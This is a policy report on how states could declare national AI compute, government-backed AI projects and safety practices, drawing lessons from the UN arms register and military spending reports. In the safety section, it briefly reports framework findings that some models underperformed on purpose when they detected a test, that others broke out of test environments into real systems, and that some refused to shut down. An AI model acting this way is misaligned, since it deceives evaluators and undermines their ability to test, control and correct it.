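In *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), the OECD reported that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. The first systematic attempts to fill this gap covered only public clouds, whose customers rent computers over the internet. They counted the locations where customers can rent AI chips, because cloud companies publish lists of those locations.

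In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of the cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, run by six large American and Chinese cloud companies. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the five Nvidia chips they looked for. Of those 101 regions, 27 were in China and 22 were in the United States.

In March 2025 the United States hosted around 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance and China around 15 per cent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The Oxford census would put China ahead if its count of regions were taken as a measure of compute. The two studies differ in date, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* includes private clusters, but the main reason for the contrast is probably that the census counts a region once whether it has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. The chip types in the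 census hinted at this, since eight American regions offered the H100, then the most powerful of the five types, and no Chinese region did.

The Oxford researchers tried to get the missing quantities by interviewing ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies. None would or could give a number. The companies treat the quantities, and especially their distribution among regions, as highly confidential. A government that relied on a voluntary questionnaire might get no numbers either.

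A later Oxford census covered nine companies and found 132 regions with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27. Some of the EU's increase from 11 in the first census may be real growth, but the researchers had also added three European providers, so the change does not measure growth alone. National declarations would be similarly hard to compare if a government widened its survey from one year to the next without recalculating the earlier figures.

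The OECD worked with Oxford researchers on its own version of the method. In *The geography of AI compute*, it reports that 13 of its member countries hosted public cloud compute suitable for training advanced systems in a 2023 pilot study. Four more had compute suitable only for running them, and the rest had none. The OECD has since automated the count. Its software queries the providers' systems and sorts the results by "availability zone", a smaller unit than a region. Each zone gets one of four grades according to the best chip it offers. A single A100, a chip from 2020, is enough for the top grade, which also covers the far faster B300.

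The OECD acknowledges that this method cannot show how many chips a zone has, and hopes to add estimates of energy use and data-centre capacity. For now, its data would help a government check that it hasn't forgotten a provider or a city, but would not provide a single figure for the declaration.

### Making companies report

The United States came closest to collecting the right data. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about any large computing cluster they acquired, built or possessed, including its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the requirement applied to machines in one data centre that were connected by fast links and could together do 10^20 operations a second.

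That was a high threshold, and the order did not state a precision. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, or about half as many at 8 bits. The state in the worked example has 1.43 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total at 16 bits, so a similar law there would have produced no reports unless about 70 per cent of that compute was in one cluster. The threshold was reasonable for finding places where someone could train a frontier model, which was the order's purpose, but it would not have produced a national total.

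In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the information every quarter. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report clusters.

The European Union has a broader reporting requirement, aimed at energy efficiency. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report every year. Their reports cover installed power, energy and water use, and server and storage capacity, among other things, but not the number or type of AI chips. The public sees only aggregate figures, and data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

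An EU government could use these returns to list most of its significant sites and their power. It could not confidently convert that power into compute, even after excluding the many data centres that do no AI work. The 190 megawatts of chips in the worked example could be either 271,000 H100s or 475,000 H20s, and the H100s would have nearly four times the combined 16-bit speed.

China's industry ministry already publishes a national total in FLOP/s, so it evidently gathers data from operators in some form. But others cannot recalculate the figure by chip model or at another precision from the total alone.

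In each case, the government would still need a fairly short questionnaire. Scher and colleagues propose that each state register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips and how they are connected, and a government could ask companies nearly the same questions. It would have to decide which companies should answer. A cloud company may own chips that sit in a landlord's data centre and run under contract for an AI developer, and if all three report them, those chips will be counted three times. The owner is the natural choice, because its accounts already list the chips as assets. Officials could then use the landlord's list of tenants to find owners that had not replied.

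## Which AI projects and safety practices would a state declare?

A state could borrow a definition from nuclear safeguards and declare every AI project that it funds, controls or specifically authorises, or that others carry out on its behalf. That would cover most national AI programmes but miss some of the largest private ones, which would need a separate list. On safety, a state could report how it tests models, which results would stop a release, how developers protect their models from theft, and how many serious incidents occurred. Companies and governments already publish some of this, but mostly describe procedures and leave out results.

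### A definition from nuclear safeguards

Since 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has asked states to add a protocol to their inspection agreements. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reprints the model text. Article 2 requires a state to declare nuclear fuel research "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state, wherever the research takes place.

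The clause covers research that uses no nuclear material. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain that engineers can develop enrichment centrifuges to an advanced stage without any uranium, so an inventory of material would miss their work. A chip count would similarly miss some AI research, because researchers can find better training methods using few chips.

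According to the guidelines, the clause is meant to cover any research that involves the state, for instance through ownership, funding, administrative control or licensing. Such research can be privately funded or located abroad. The guidelines' sample declaration, for an imaginary country called Ruritania, lists a privately funded study of laser enrichment, because a government laboratory carries it out, and a nuclear waste study located in another country.

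The protocol has looser rules for private research without state involvement. A state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain highly radioactive waste.

Theoretical and basic research is exempt. The IAEA suggests identifying it by asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help develop one of the listed nuclear processes. These questions would work poorly for AI, since a university can train a language model out of scientific curiosity and put it to use the same week. A minimum size would probably work better for excluding small academic projects.

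### Six tests for an AI project

The nuclear clause can be turned into four tests for AI, and two more deal with features of the AI industry, its dependence on compute and the size of its private projects:

- *Funding:* a public body pays for the project through a grant, a loan, a contract or a share purchase.
- *Control:* a public body owns the developer or directs its work.
- *Authorisation:* a public body has selected or approved this particular project.
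- *Compute supplied:* a public body provides the chips or pays for time on them.
- *Government as customer:* a public body buys or uses the result.
- *Size of training run:* the developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train one model, the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

The word "specifically" in the authorisation test means that registration alone doesn't count. China requires most generative AI services for the public to register with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and the United States has no such register. If registration counted, nearly every Chinese chatbot would be classed as a state project, while its American equivalent would be classed as private.

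An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the size test's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Varland's national language model, trained on 12,000 rented chips of similar speed, would reach it in about 24 days.

The table applies the tests to seven cases. The entries are based on the terms the sponsors have announced, mostly in 2025. "Unclear" means that those terms don't settle the question.

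| Project | Funding | Control | Authorisation | Compute supplied | Government as customer | Run above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's AI platform for science | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Stargate, data centres for OpenAI in the United States | By Abu Dhabi, not Washington | No | Not formally | No | Indirectly | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute backed by the city | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
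| South Korea's sovereign model programme, in which companies compete to build national models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Planned | Probably not |
| HUMAIN, a developer set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium building open language models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| OpenAI's 2025 contract with the US Defense Department | Yes, as payment | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |

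A *funding* test would cover nearly every project, but if it were the only test, the United Arab Emirates would declare Stargate and the United States would not. President Trump presented the venture at the White House in January 2025, but the money was to come from private companies and from MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi.

*Control* is too narrow a criterion for deciding which projects to declare. It would exclude South Korea's programme, where the government chooses the companies and helps them with chips and data but leaves the engineering to them. It would also exclude OpenEuroLLM, which universities, companies and computing centres run together.

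*Authorisation* adds no project here that funding doesn't already catch. It would matter where a government picked a national champion but paid nothing.

The *compute supplied* criterion covers the programmes of governments that own supercomputers, but it can also cover private projects. In November 2025 HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company, agreed to build a large data centre for xAI, an American developer. If HUMAIN's chips count as state support, any model that xAI trains there would count as a Saudi project. Exempting customers who pay the market price would avoid this.

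*Government as customer* is the weakest test because it would cover every developer whose chatbot civil servants use, which in the United States includes all the leading companies. It is useful only if limited to cases where the government commissioned the development itself, as in the defence contract.

Stargate is the only project that clearly meets the *size* test, and the only one that fails most of the other tests. Several national programmes would fail the size test because their budgets are small by the standards of the largest companies.

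No single test of government backing is enough, but most of the tests can be combined. An AI project is government-backed if a public body pays for a substantial part of it, controls it, selects it by name, gives it compute below the market price or orders its development. "Public body" has to include cities, regions and state-owned funds, or China could leave the Shanghai laboratory out of its declaration. "Substantial" needs a minimum share, perhaps a tenth of the project's cost, so that start-ups with only a small research grant don't qualify.

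A state should list large private training runs separately from government-backed projects, because a project's size doesn't indicate who backs it. The government would make every reasonable effort to report these private runs. The United States would then declare the Genesis Mission and the defence contract as government-backed, and OpenAI's largest training runs as private. Readers interested in frontier AI might learn more from the private list.

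The IAEA asks for a separate entry for each organisation and location, including those abroad. For a cross-border project such as OpenEuroLLM, each EU country would list its own participants and name the consortium, so that readers don't mistake one project for several.

### What an entry would say

The IAEA wants a general description at the level of the programme or project, with no technical details. An entry gives the title and a reference number, the state's connection to the work, a short description, the objectives and how far the researchers have met them, the intended use, and any foreign partner. An AI entry would also need to give the number of chips assigned and the size of the largest training run.

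Varland's entry for its national model might read: "The Ministry of Science funds Project 26-01, and the national university runs it on 12,000 rented chips. The model is intended to answer questions about public services. Training finished in October at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and safety tests are in progress. The project has no foreign partner." An official could write this in a few minutes if the university had kept the figures.

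Under the nuclear protocol, states update their entries by 15 May each year and say so if nothing has changed. They list a project one last time after it stops. The same rule would be useful for AI, because if a project vanished from the list without explanation, other states couldn't tell whether it had failed, finished or become secret.

### Classified work and private contractors

The nuclear model offers little guidance on secret projects. The protocol allows "managed access", under which a state can shield sensitive information during an inspector's visit, but a voluntary declaration involves no visits. The protocol's foreword, in the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lets nuclear-weapon states choose which measures they consider useful in their own case. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI compute, are both nuclear-weapon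 states, so neither had to accept every measure. The United States kept a right to exclude activities of direct significance to its national security.

A state could omit classified projects, give only their number, or give their number and rough size. Varland's return lists "one defence project, without details", which could be a chatbot for army clerks or the largest training run in the country. A range for the number of chips assigned, such as "1,000 to 10,000", would give readers much more information without revealing the project's purpose or location. However, outsiders could not confirm the range, and a government could shorten its public list by classifying a civilian project.

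States also contract AI work to private developers. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A military version of a commercial model is usually a modified copy, and nearly all the compute went into the original. If a state declared only the contracted work, the entry would describe a small project and omit that it started from one of the most capable models in the world. The entry should therefore name the model the contractor is building on, even if the rest stays secret.

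### What a safety return could contain

A project list shows what a government supports, but not how carefully anyone handles the results. The fourth part of Varland's return dealt with safety in two sentences. A fuller version would have five headings, and the quality of the answers would vary a great deal:

| Heading | An answer that says little | An answer others could use |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | "Developers test their models carefully" | Who tests which models, for which dangers and at what stage; how many models they tested and how many they held back |
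| Danger thresholds | "We do not accept unreasonable risks" | The test result that requires a safeguard or stops a release, and whether any model reached it |
| Security of model weights | "Protection is strong" | The security standard, who checked it and when; which models have public weights |
| Incident reporting | "Companies inform the government" | What counts as an incident, the deadline, and the number of reports in the year |
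| Responsible authority | The name of a ministry | A named office and contact, its legal powers, and whether it also develops AI |

*Tests before release.* A declaration that a model passed its tests can mislead even if it is honest. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, reports in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that some models performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, and that others broke out of the test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems. A return should therefore describe the test conditions, including whether anyone independent of the developer took part. Governments could agree more easily on what to describe if they first compared testing practices, as the United States and China expect to do.

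Danger thresholds may be the hardest part of a declaration for countries to compare. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. TC260 grades risk by the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence and the scale of use. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports five grades. Under such a scheme, one model could get a low grade in a shop and a high one in a hospital, whereas a threshold for weapons knowledge would apply to it everywhere. Two governments could therefore both report "no model above grade three" and mean different things.

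A government could save effort by attaching its companies' own safety frameworks to its declaration. Twelve companies published such frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the companies' commitments against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and assigns responsibility for them, and would make a reasonable checklist for officials. But attaching the frameworks would not commit the government itself to anything, because the commitments in them are the companies'.

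*Security of model weights.* Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model. No government will describe its defences in detail, because that would help thieves. Theft matters less for many Chinese models because their developers publish the weights, a practice that Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* says they have increasingly promoted. TC260 acknowledges that users can weaken or remove the safety mechanisms of open models, and developers cannot repair every copy. A declaration on open models should therefore focus on what happens before publication.

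*Incident reporting.* According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause.

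American guidance is looser. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for AI incidents, including notifying everyone affected, informing the authorities when required, and telling the public when appropriate, according to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026).

An annual declaration would arrive too late to warn of a particular incident, but it could give the country's rules for reporting incidents and the year's total. A country that reports 40 incidents may simply have better reporting than one that reports none, and officials who expect foreign criticism of a high total have a reason to define incidents narrowly.

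*Responsible authority* is the easiest heading to fill in. Saudi Arabia would name its Data and AI Authority, which both develops and oversees AI, according to Mondaq's *What Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework Means For Organisations*. Foreign governments would want to know about this dual role, because the authority may be judging its own work. Its April 2026 risk framework sets no rules for testing models, so a Saudi declaration would need another source for the first heading. The United States would find it harder to name one authority, because several agencies share responsibility for AI.

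### The Hiroshima reports and the Chinese framework

The closest thing to an international safety declaration is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD has run since February 2025. Through it, the OECD asks AI developers to explain how they follow a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The questionnaire has seven parts, including risk evaluation, information security, incident management and organisational governance, so it touches on most of the headings above. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them.

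These reports don't cover governments. A defence ministry's model, or one that a state laboratory trains for its own use, would appear only if its developer chose to report. The questions are mainly about methods, so a company can explain at length how it looks for dangerous capabilities without saying what it found in a particular model. None of them covers how much compute the developer has. Participation is uneven, and the first group of reports in 2025 included none from a major Chinese developer.

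China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, after drafting it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This was the third version in three years. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second as non-binding but a possible preview of standards and regulations.

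Chinese diplomats already use the framework much as they might use a declaration. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers, a foreign ministry spokesman cited the new version as evidence of China's efforts. The framework also has an English version, presumably for foreign readers.

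It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, more concretely than the Hiroshima questionnaire does. According to OhmyNews, an appendix calls for each agent to have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, for a person to approve high-risk actions, and for operators to withdraw an agent's credentials when they retire it.

The framework doesn't report whether developers do these things. Its table of contents has no heading for test results, incident figures or named projects. One passage describes models that refused to shut down but doesn't name the models or their developers, so a reader can't tell whether any of them were Chinese.

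The framework also treats export controls as a safety matter. TC260's list of risks to computing facilities includes supply cut-offs by "individual countries" that exploit technological monopolies. If China's safety declaration followed the framework, it would include a complaint about American chip policy, which US officials would probably not accept as safety information.

Chinese regulators could report more than the framework contains. According to Outlook India, China relies on duties for developers, security assessments and outside testing, and has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Officials who run such assessments could report how many models they examined in a year, how many failed and what the developers had to change. Other governments with testing institutes could do the same. Such a summary would not help anyone steal a model or reveal how it works, but an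 authority that had never blocked a model's release might be reluctant to say so.

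## What has the UN register of arms transfers shown about voluntary reporting?

The United Nations has asked its members every year since 1993 to report the major weapons they exported and imported in the previous year, but most no longer do. The UN Register of Conventional Arms still covers most of the trade because the largest exporters usually report. It is less reliable on individual sales, since exporters and importers often give different figures for the same sale or leave it out. A register of AI chip shipments could probably also cover most of the trade with few participants, since few places make advanced chips. But smuggling would be hard to detect, and the register would miss chips that a country makes for itself and computing power that it rents abroad.

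### How the Register works

Diplomats at the League of Nations debated a regular exchange of arms figures in the 1920s. Little came of the idea until Iraq, which had bought most of its arsenal abroad, invaded Kuwait in 1990. *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024) describes an unprecedented consensus after the Gulf War that a build-up of advanced weapons could help cause a conflict. In December 1991 the General Assembly voted 150 to none, with two abstentions, to create a register that would make such build-ups visible.

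The Register covers seven categories of weapons that the UN considers indispensable to offensive operations:

| Category | Main threshold |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tons, with a gun of at least 75 mm |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Room for four or more infantrymen, or a weapon of at least 12.5 mm or a missile launcher |
| Large-calibre artillery | At least 75 mm |
| Combat aircraft and armed drones | Able to use weapons |
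| Attack helicopters, crewed or not | Able to use weapons |
| Warships | At least 500 tons, or smaller with missiles or torpedoes that reach 25 km |
| Missiles and launchers | A range of at least 25 km; also portable anti-aircraft launchers |

Each February the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) asks governments for the previous year's figures, and they have until 31 May to reply. They report how many items in each category they exported to or imported from each country. A state that bought 10 tanks of one type and 15 of another from the same seller may write just "25". Listing the types and adding other remarks is optional. A state that traded nothing should send a "nil return". UNODA then puts all the returns in a public database.

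Governments can also report how many weapons they hold and how many they bought from domestic manufacturers, but the UN asks for this less firmly and few do it. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) calls on all states to report transfers, but only on those "in a position to do so" to report holdings and national production. A review by government experts, published by the United Nations (2016), found that an average of 10 states a year reported national production in 2012–15, down from 21 in 2008–11. More states reported holdings, with 25 doing so in 2013 and again in 2015.

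### Who reports?

Participation peaked at 124 returns for 2001 and stayed above 100 until 2006, according to *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman, 2019). It then fell to 45 for 2016 and 48 for 2017, about a quarter of the UN's 193 members. It has since partly recovered, with UNODA counting 74 returns in 2023 and 65 in 2024. By late August 2026, about 72 states had reported for 2025.

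The number of governments counted as reporting to the register for a given year depends on when the count is made. When the Secretary-General reported on 2017, he had received returns from only 36 governments (United Nations 2018), and 12 more had arrived by the following March. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that late returns usually raise the final number.

Much of the decline came from states that had nothing to declare. Nil returns fell from about 60 of 113 returns (53 per cent) in 2007 to 13 of 52 (25 per cent) in 2012, which accounts for roughly 47 of the 61 returns lost. This did little harm to the trade figures, but it made a missing return harder to interpret, because a state that files nothing may have bought nothing or may be hiding a large purchase. The experts therefore recommended a "rolling" nil return that stays valid for up to three years.

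Many states that support the Register politically do not report to it. United Nations experts found that 69 of the 163 states that voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on arms transparency in 2011 or 2013 did not report at all in 2011–15. Even among the 96 states that co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 filed nothing.

Part of the explanation is administrative. South-East Asian officials told Wezeman and colleagues that they had too little time between the request and the deadline, because several agencies have to supply and clear the data. Staff also move to other posts, and their successors may not know why or how the country reported. The officials agreed that the Register is unfair to importers, since it covers nearly all their purchases while arms-producing states can keep theirs secret, but said this had not influenced their decisions on whether to report. The interviews covered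 only three countries, so this may not be true elsewhere.

A legal duty to report helps, but many states still do not report. The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, requires its members to submit almost the same figures that the Register collects. By March 2019, 61 per cent of the states that owed a treaty report for 2017 had filed one, compared with 25 per cent for the Register. Eighteen states had reported under the treaty but not to the Register, even though they had already compiled the figures. Treaty members may also share their reports only with other members, and 19 of the 69 that reported for 2022 did so.

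### How can a quarter of states cover 90 per cent of the trade?

UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade. Coverage can be this high despite low participation because a sale appears in the database if either the buyer or the seller reports it, and a few countries sell most of the weapons. Wezeman calculates that the ten largest exporters made 89 per cent of all exports of major arms in 2013–17. All of them except Israel reported for 2017, and those nine accounted for 86 per cent of those exports.

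The importers' returns alone would cover well under half of the trade. Only three of the ten largest importers reported for 2017.

The 90 per cent estimate is probably too high, because it is based on which exporters file returns, not on whether each return is complete. Russia, the second-largest exporter, has never reported any exports to Egypt or Algeria, the world's third- and seventh-largest importers in 2013–17, although official Russian sources mention such exports. The estimate also reveals little about equipment outside the seven categories. The World Peace Foundation's *How big is the International Arms Trade* (2018) points out that these categories omit military electronics and sensors, as well as transport and tanker aircraft.

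### When the two sides disagree

The UN asks both the exporter and the importer to report a sale, so an exporter's report can show what an importer left out. In its report for 2017, Australia refused to say how many missiles or launchers it had imported from the United States, but the United States reported sending it four.

Wezeman checked all the returns for 2017 in this way, and counted entries as a match even if their numbers differed by up to 25 per cent. Exporters had entered 306 lines, each recording one type of transfer to one country. Half of these lines, 153, named importers that had filed no return, so they could not be checked. Another 81 lines named importers that had filed a return, but only 20 of these lines had a match. Of the 53 import lines that should have had a match in an exporter's return, again only 20 did.

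Exporters named 86 states as customers. Of these, 33 had filed a return, and 15 of the 33 had reported that they imported nothing.

These contradictions can arise without anyone lying. The two governments may put a vehicle in different categories, or one may record it in December and the other in January. The United States doesn't report weapons that it leases or lends, since it still owns them, but the borrower often lists them as imports. Some returns also contain irrelevant items. For years, most of the United Kingdom's export entries have been museum pieces or collectors' items.

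A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions, and the Register invites each state to name a contact official for this purpose. But the method fails if neither side reports a transfer. In 2017 Russia announced the delivery of at least four tanks to Belarus, but neither country reported it to the Register, though both normally file returns. Wezeman lists a simple mistake and a private agreement between buyer and seller as possible reasons for such gaps.

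### What the major powers left out

Russia reports in most years, so its omissions are more informative than a failure to report would be. In 2017 it delivered up to 15 combat aircraft and up to 15 attack helicopters to Egypt. Russian media, the manufacturer and the president's office all mentioned the deliveries, but Russia left them out of its return.

The United States reports more dependably but has also missed large deliveries. It reported the first 18 of 36 attack helicopters for South Korea in 2016 but left out the other 18 in 2017. American and South Korean officials had spoken openly about the helicopters, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than secrecy.

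In the late 1990s, China stopped reporting for nearly a decade because the United States had listed arms sales to Taiwan in its own reports. After resuming, China missed at least one deadline by a wide margin, and the World Peace Foundation names it among the states that failed to report for 2015. For 2017, China reported selling missiles or launchers to Pakistan but entered the quantity as "not declared".

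Few states in the Middle East report to the Register. Only Lebanon and Qatar did so in 2012–15, according to the United Nations experts. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq were all among the ten largest arms importers of 2013–17, so the Register lacked reports from major buyers in the region whose arms build-up had led to its creation. Most of its information about these countries comes from their suppliers.

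States are most secretive about missiles, even states that are otherwise open. Sweden has called its missile numbers "classified", and the United Kingdom and Japan withhold the size of their stocks. Wezeman suggests that this is because missiles are ammunition, and ammunition levels often reveal more about a country's ability to fight than the number of its tanks or ships. Chip counts also reveal capability, so governments might likewise name the chip models they import but withhold the quantities.

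### What the expert reviews could not change

Groups of government experts have reviewed the Register about every three years since 1994 and have managed some technical changes. They lowered the threshold for artillery from 100 mm to 75 mm and for warships from 750 tons to 500, and they added portable anti-aircraft launchers and armed drones.

The experts have had much less success in expanding the Register. In 1991 the General Assembly intended to extend it to holdings and national production, which would have removed the bias against importers. More than three decades later, reporting on both is still optional. The experts also discussed small arms for 16 years before agreeing in 2016 to try a separate form for them, and small arms are still not a full eighth category.

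In October 2025 one delegation told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was sceptical about expanding the Register, according to a United Nations transcript. It complained that others had used the Register for purposes outside its scope, including arms embargoes. Chinese officials could raise the same objection to a chip register because of US export controls.

### A register for AI chips

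A chip register could copy most of the UN form but would need its own categories:

| Category | What a state would count |
|---|---|
| I. Loose AI chips | Chips and circuit boards shipped without a server |
| II. AI servers | Computers with AI chips installed |
| III. AI racks | Cabinets delivered with servers and network already built in |
| IV. Unfinished chips | Processors that still need packaging, and the high-speed memory that goes with them |

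Each line in the first three categories would also have to give the chip model and the number of chips. Otherwise "100 units" could mean 100 loose chips or 100 racks holding 7,200 chips in total. The fourth category would give some warning of domestic production in countries that import the parts.

An AI register would need to revise its definitions often, because a speed threshold for chips could be out of date in a few years, whereas a tank from 1991 still counts as a tank under the UN Register's rules. The experts' record suggests that a diplomatic committee would be too slow, so it would be better to let a technical office update the list of chip models every year. States would also have to report sooner. Under the UN timetable, a chip that crossed a border in January 2026 would not have to be reported until the end of May 2027.

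Suppose that Corvia, another invented country, makes servers with eight AI chips each and sells them to Varland. Their returns for the same year disagree:

| | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Corvia's return: exports to Varland | 6,000 | 48,000 |
| Varland's return: imports from Corvia | 4,800 | 38,400 |
| **Difference** | **1,200** | **9,600** |
| Still at sea on 31 December | 400 | 3,200 |
| Sent by a Corvian cloud company to its own data centre in Varland, so there was no sale | 300 | 2,400 |
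| Passed through Varland to a third country | 200 | 1,600 |
| Unexplained | 300 | 2,400 |

Readers of the two returns would see only the first three rows. Officials in both countries would have to compare shipping records to work out the others, and neither government has promised to do so. Three-quarters of the difference is harmless or can at least be explained. The remaining 2,400 chips may have been misrecorded, smuggled onward or installed in a secret government project. If they are H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about four months.

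By Wezeman's standard, these two returns would match because they differ by no more than 25 per cent. That tolerance is reasonable for a few dozen tanks but too wide for chips, because a fifth of one year's shipments can be enough for a serious project. A chip register should allow more precise comparisons, since manufacturers already give their products serial numbers, though governments would probably exchange these only in confidence.

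The chip industry is concentrated in a few places, as arms exports are, and this should help an AI register as much as it helps the UN's. If the places that make and assemble most AI chips reported all their shipments, the AI register would cover most of the trade even if no importer reported anything.

The main difficulty for a chip register is Taiwan, the home of TSMC. The UN Register covers only transfers between UN member states, and Taiwan isn't one. A chip register with the same rule would omit its most important exporter, but if it included Taiwan, China might stop taking part, as it did with the arms register. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and a chip register could do the same. It could also ask the United States to report its chip designers' worldwide sales, including chips that never enter the country, provided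 no shipment was counted twice.

### What a chip register would not see

Chips often pass through trading hubs that re-export them. The UN form has a field for intermediate locations, but states seldom use it. If Varland bought 1,000 servers from Corvia and sold them to a neighbour the next year, Corvia's return would still show them in Varland. Only an export return from Varland could correct this. Adding up imports year after year would therefore overstate what the hubs have and understate what their customers have.

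*Smuggling* can leave both returns in perfect agreement. Corvia might truthfully report 30,000 chips sent to a trading port, and the port's officials might truthfully report that 30,000 arrived. If smugglers then moved 18,000 of them elsewhere, neither return would contain an error. The register could reveal the loss only if it also covered holdings, because officials could then apply a simple check:

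stock at year's end = stock at the start + imports + domestic production − exports − chips scrapped

If the port made, exported and scrapped no chips, its stock should have risen by 30,000. A rise of only 12,000 would show that 18,000 were missing, but not where they had gone. The port's government would have to count the chips in its data centres, because an estimate based on import records would include the missing ones. It might be reluctant to check thoroughly if the trade was profitable.

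Under the UN model, the American and Chinese figures would not be comparable. Most of the chips in American data centres come from factories in Asia, so American import returns would show much of the country's new compute. China's import returns would omit chips that Chinese companies make and install at home. If foreign suppliers keep losing ground in China's AI server market, as TrendForce expects, those returns would cover less and less of the compute the country adds. Imports of memory and unfinished processors would give some indication of domestic production, but less as Chinese factories start making these too. To declare its domestic chips, China would have to use the optional form for national production, which only about 10 states a year were filling in for the UN a decade ago.

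The register misses rented compute completely. When a Varland developer trains a model on 12,000 chips in Corvia, the data and the payment cross the border but the chips do not. The arms register already has trouble with American leases, even though a leased helicopter has to be moved to its user.

A chip register could include a separate line for cloud services, measured in chip-hours. The developer's 12,000 chips would come to about 17 million chip-hours if the training took 60 days. Corvia's cloud companies would have to supply that figure, but they might know only that they had billed a subsidiary in a third country.

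## What has UN reporting of military spending shown?

Since 1981 the United Nations has asked its members to report each year how much they spend on their armed forces. About a third did so in 2025. The 62 governments that had reported by July of that year did not include the three largest spenders, the United States, China and Russia. Most of the states that did not report publish a military budget at home, so secrecy explains only some of the gaps. A similar report on AI would show how much a government spends on AI and how much of that is military. It would be a poor guide to the country's compute, because companies pay for most data centres and the same sum buys more computing in some countries than in others.

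### From budget cuts to confidence building

The League of Nations ran an earlier scheme of this kind. Sixty states reported their defence budgets to it between 1925 and 1931, according to an assessment by the United Nations (2010) and SIPRI.

The UN scheme grew out of a 1973 proposal to the General Assembly that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent and give part of the savings to development aid. The proposal failed, but it led to work on a common way of reporting budgets. Experts drew up a form in 1976, and a panel later analysed trial returns from 14 states. In December 1980 the Assembly recommended that every member fill in the form by 30 April each year, as a first step towards "agreed and balanced reductions".

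The reductions never happened. Western governments wanted comparable figures before they would negotiate, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, opposed that condition. By 1994 the UN had turned the scheme into a confidence-building measure, but it kept the old reporting form, with all the detail that negotiators would have needed to decide what to cut.

### Four forms

The *standardised form* is a grid with ten columns, mostly for branches of the armed forces, such as land, naval, air and strategic forces. Its rows list 28 items, including nuclear warheads and unarmoured vehicles, under four types of cost: personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement and construction, and research and development. A complete return would therefore have 280 entries before any totals.

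The *simplified form*, which the UN added in 2002, has columns for land, naval, air and other forces, and lists only the broad types of cost. A state can also report a *single figure* for all its military spending, or file a *nil return* if it spends nothing.

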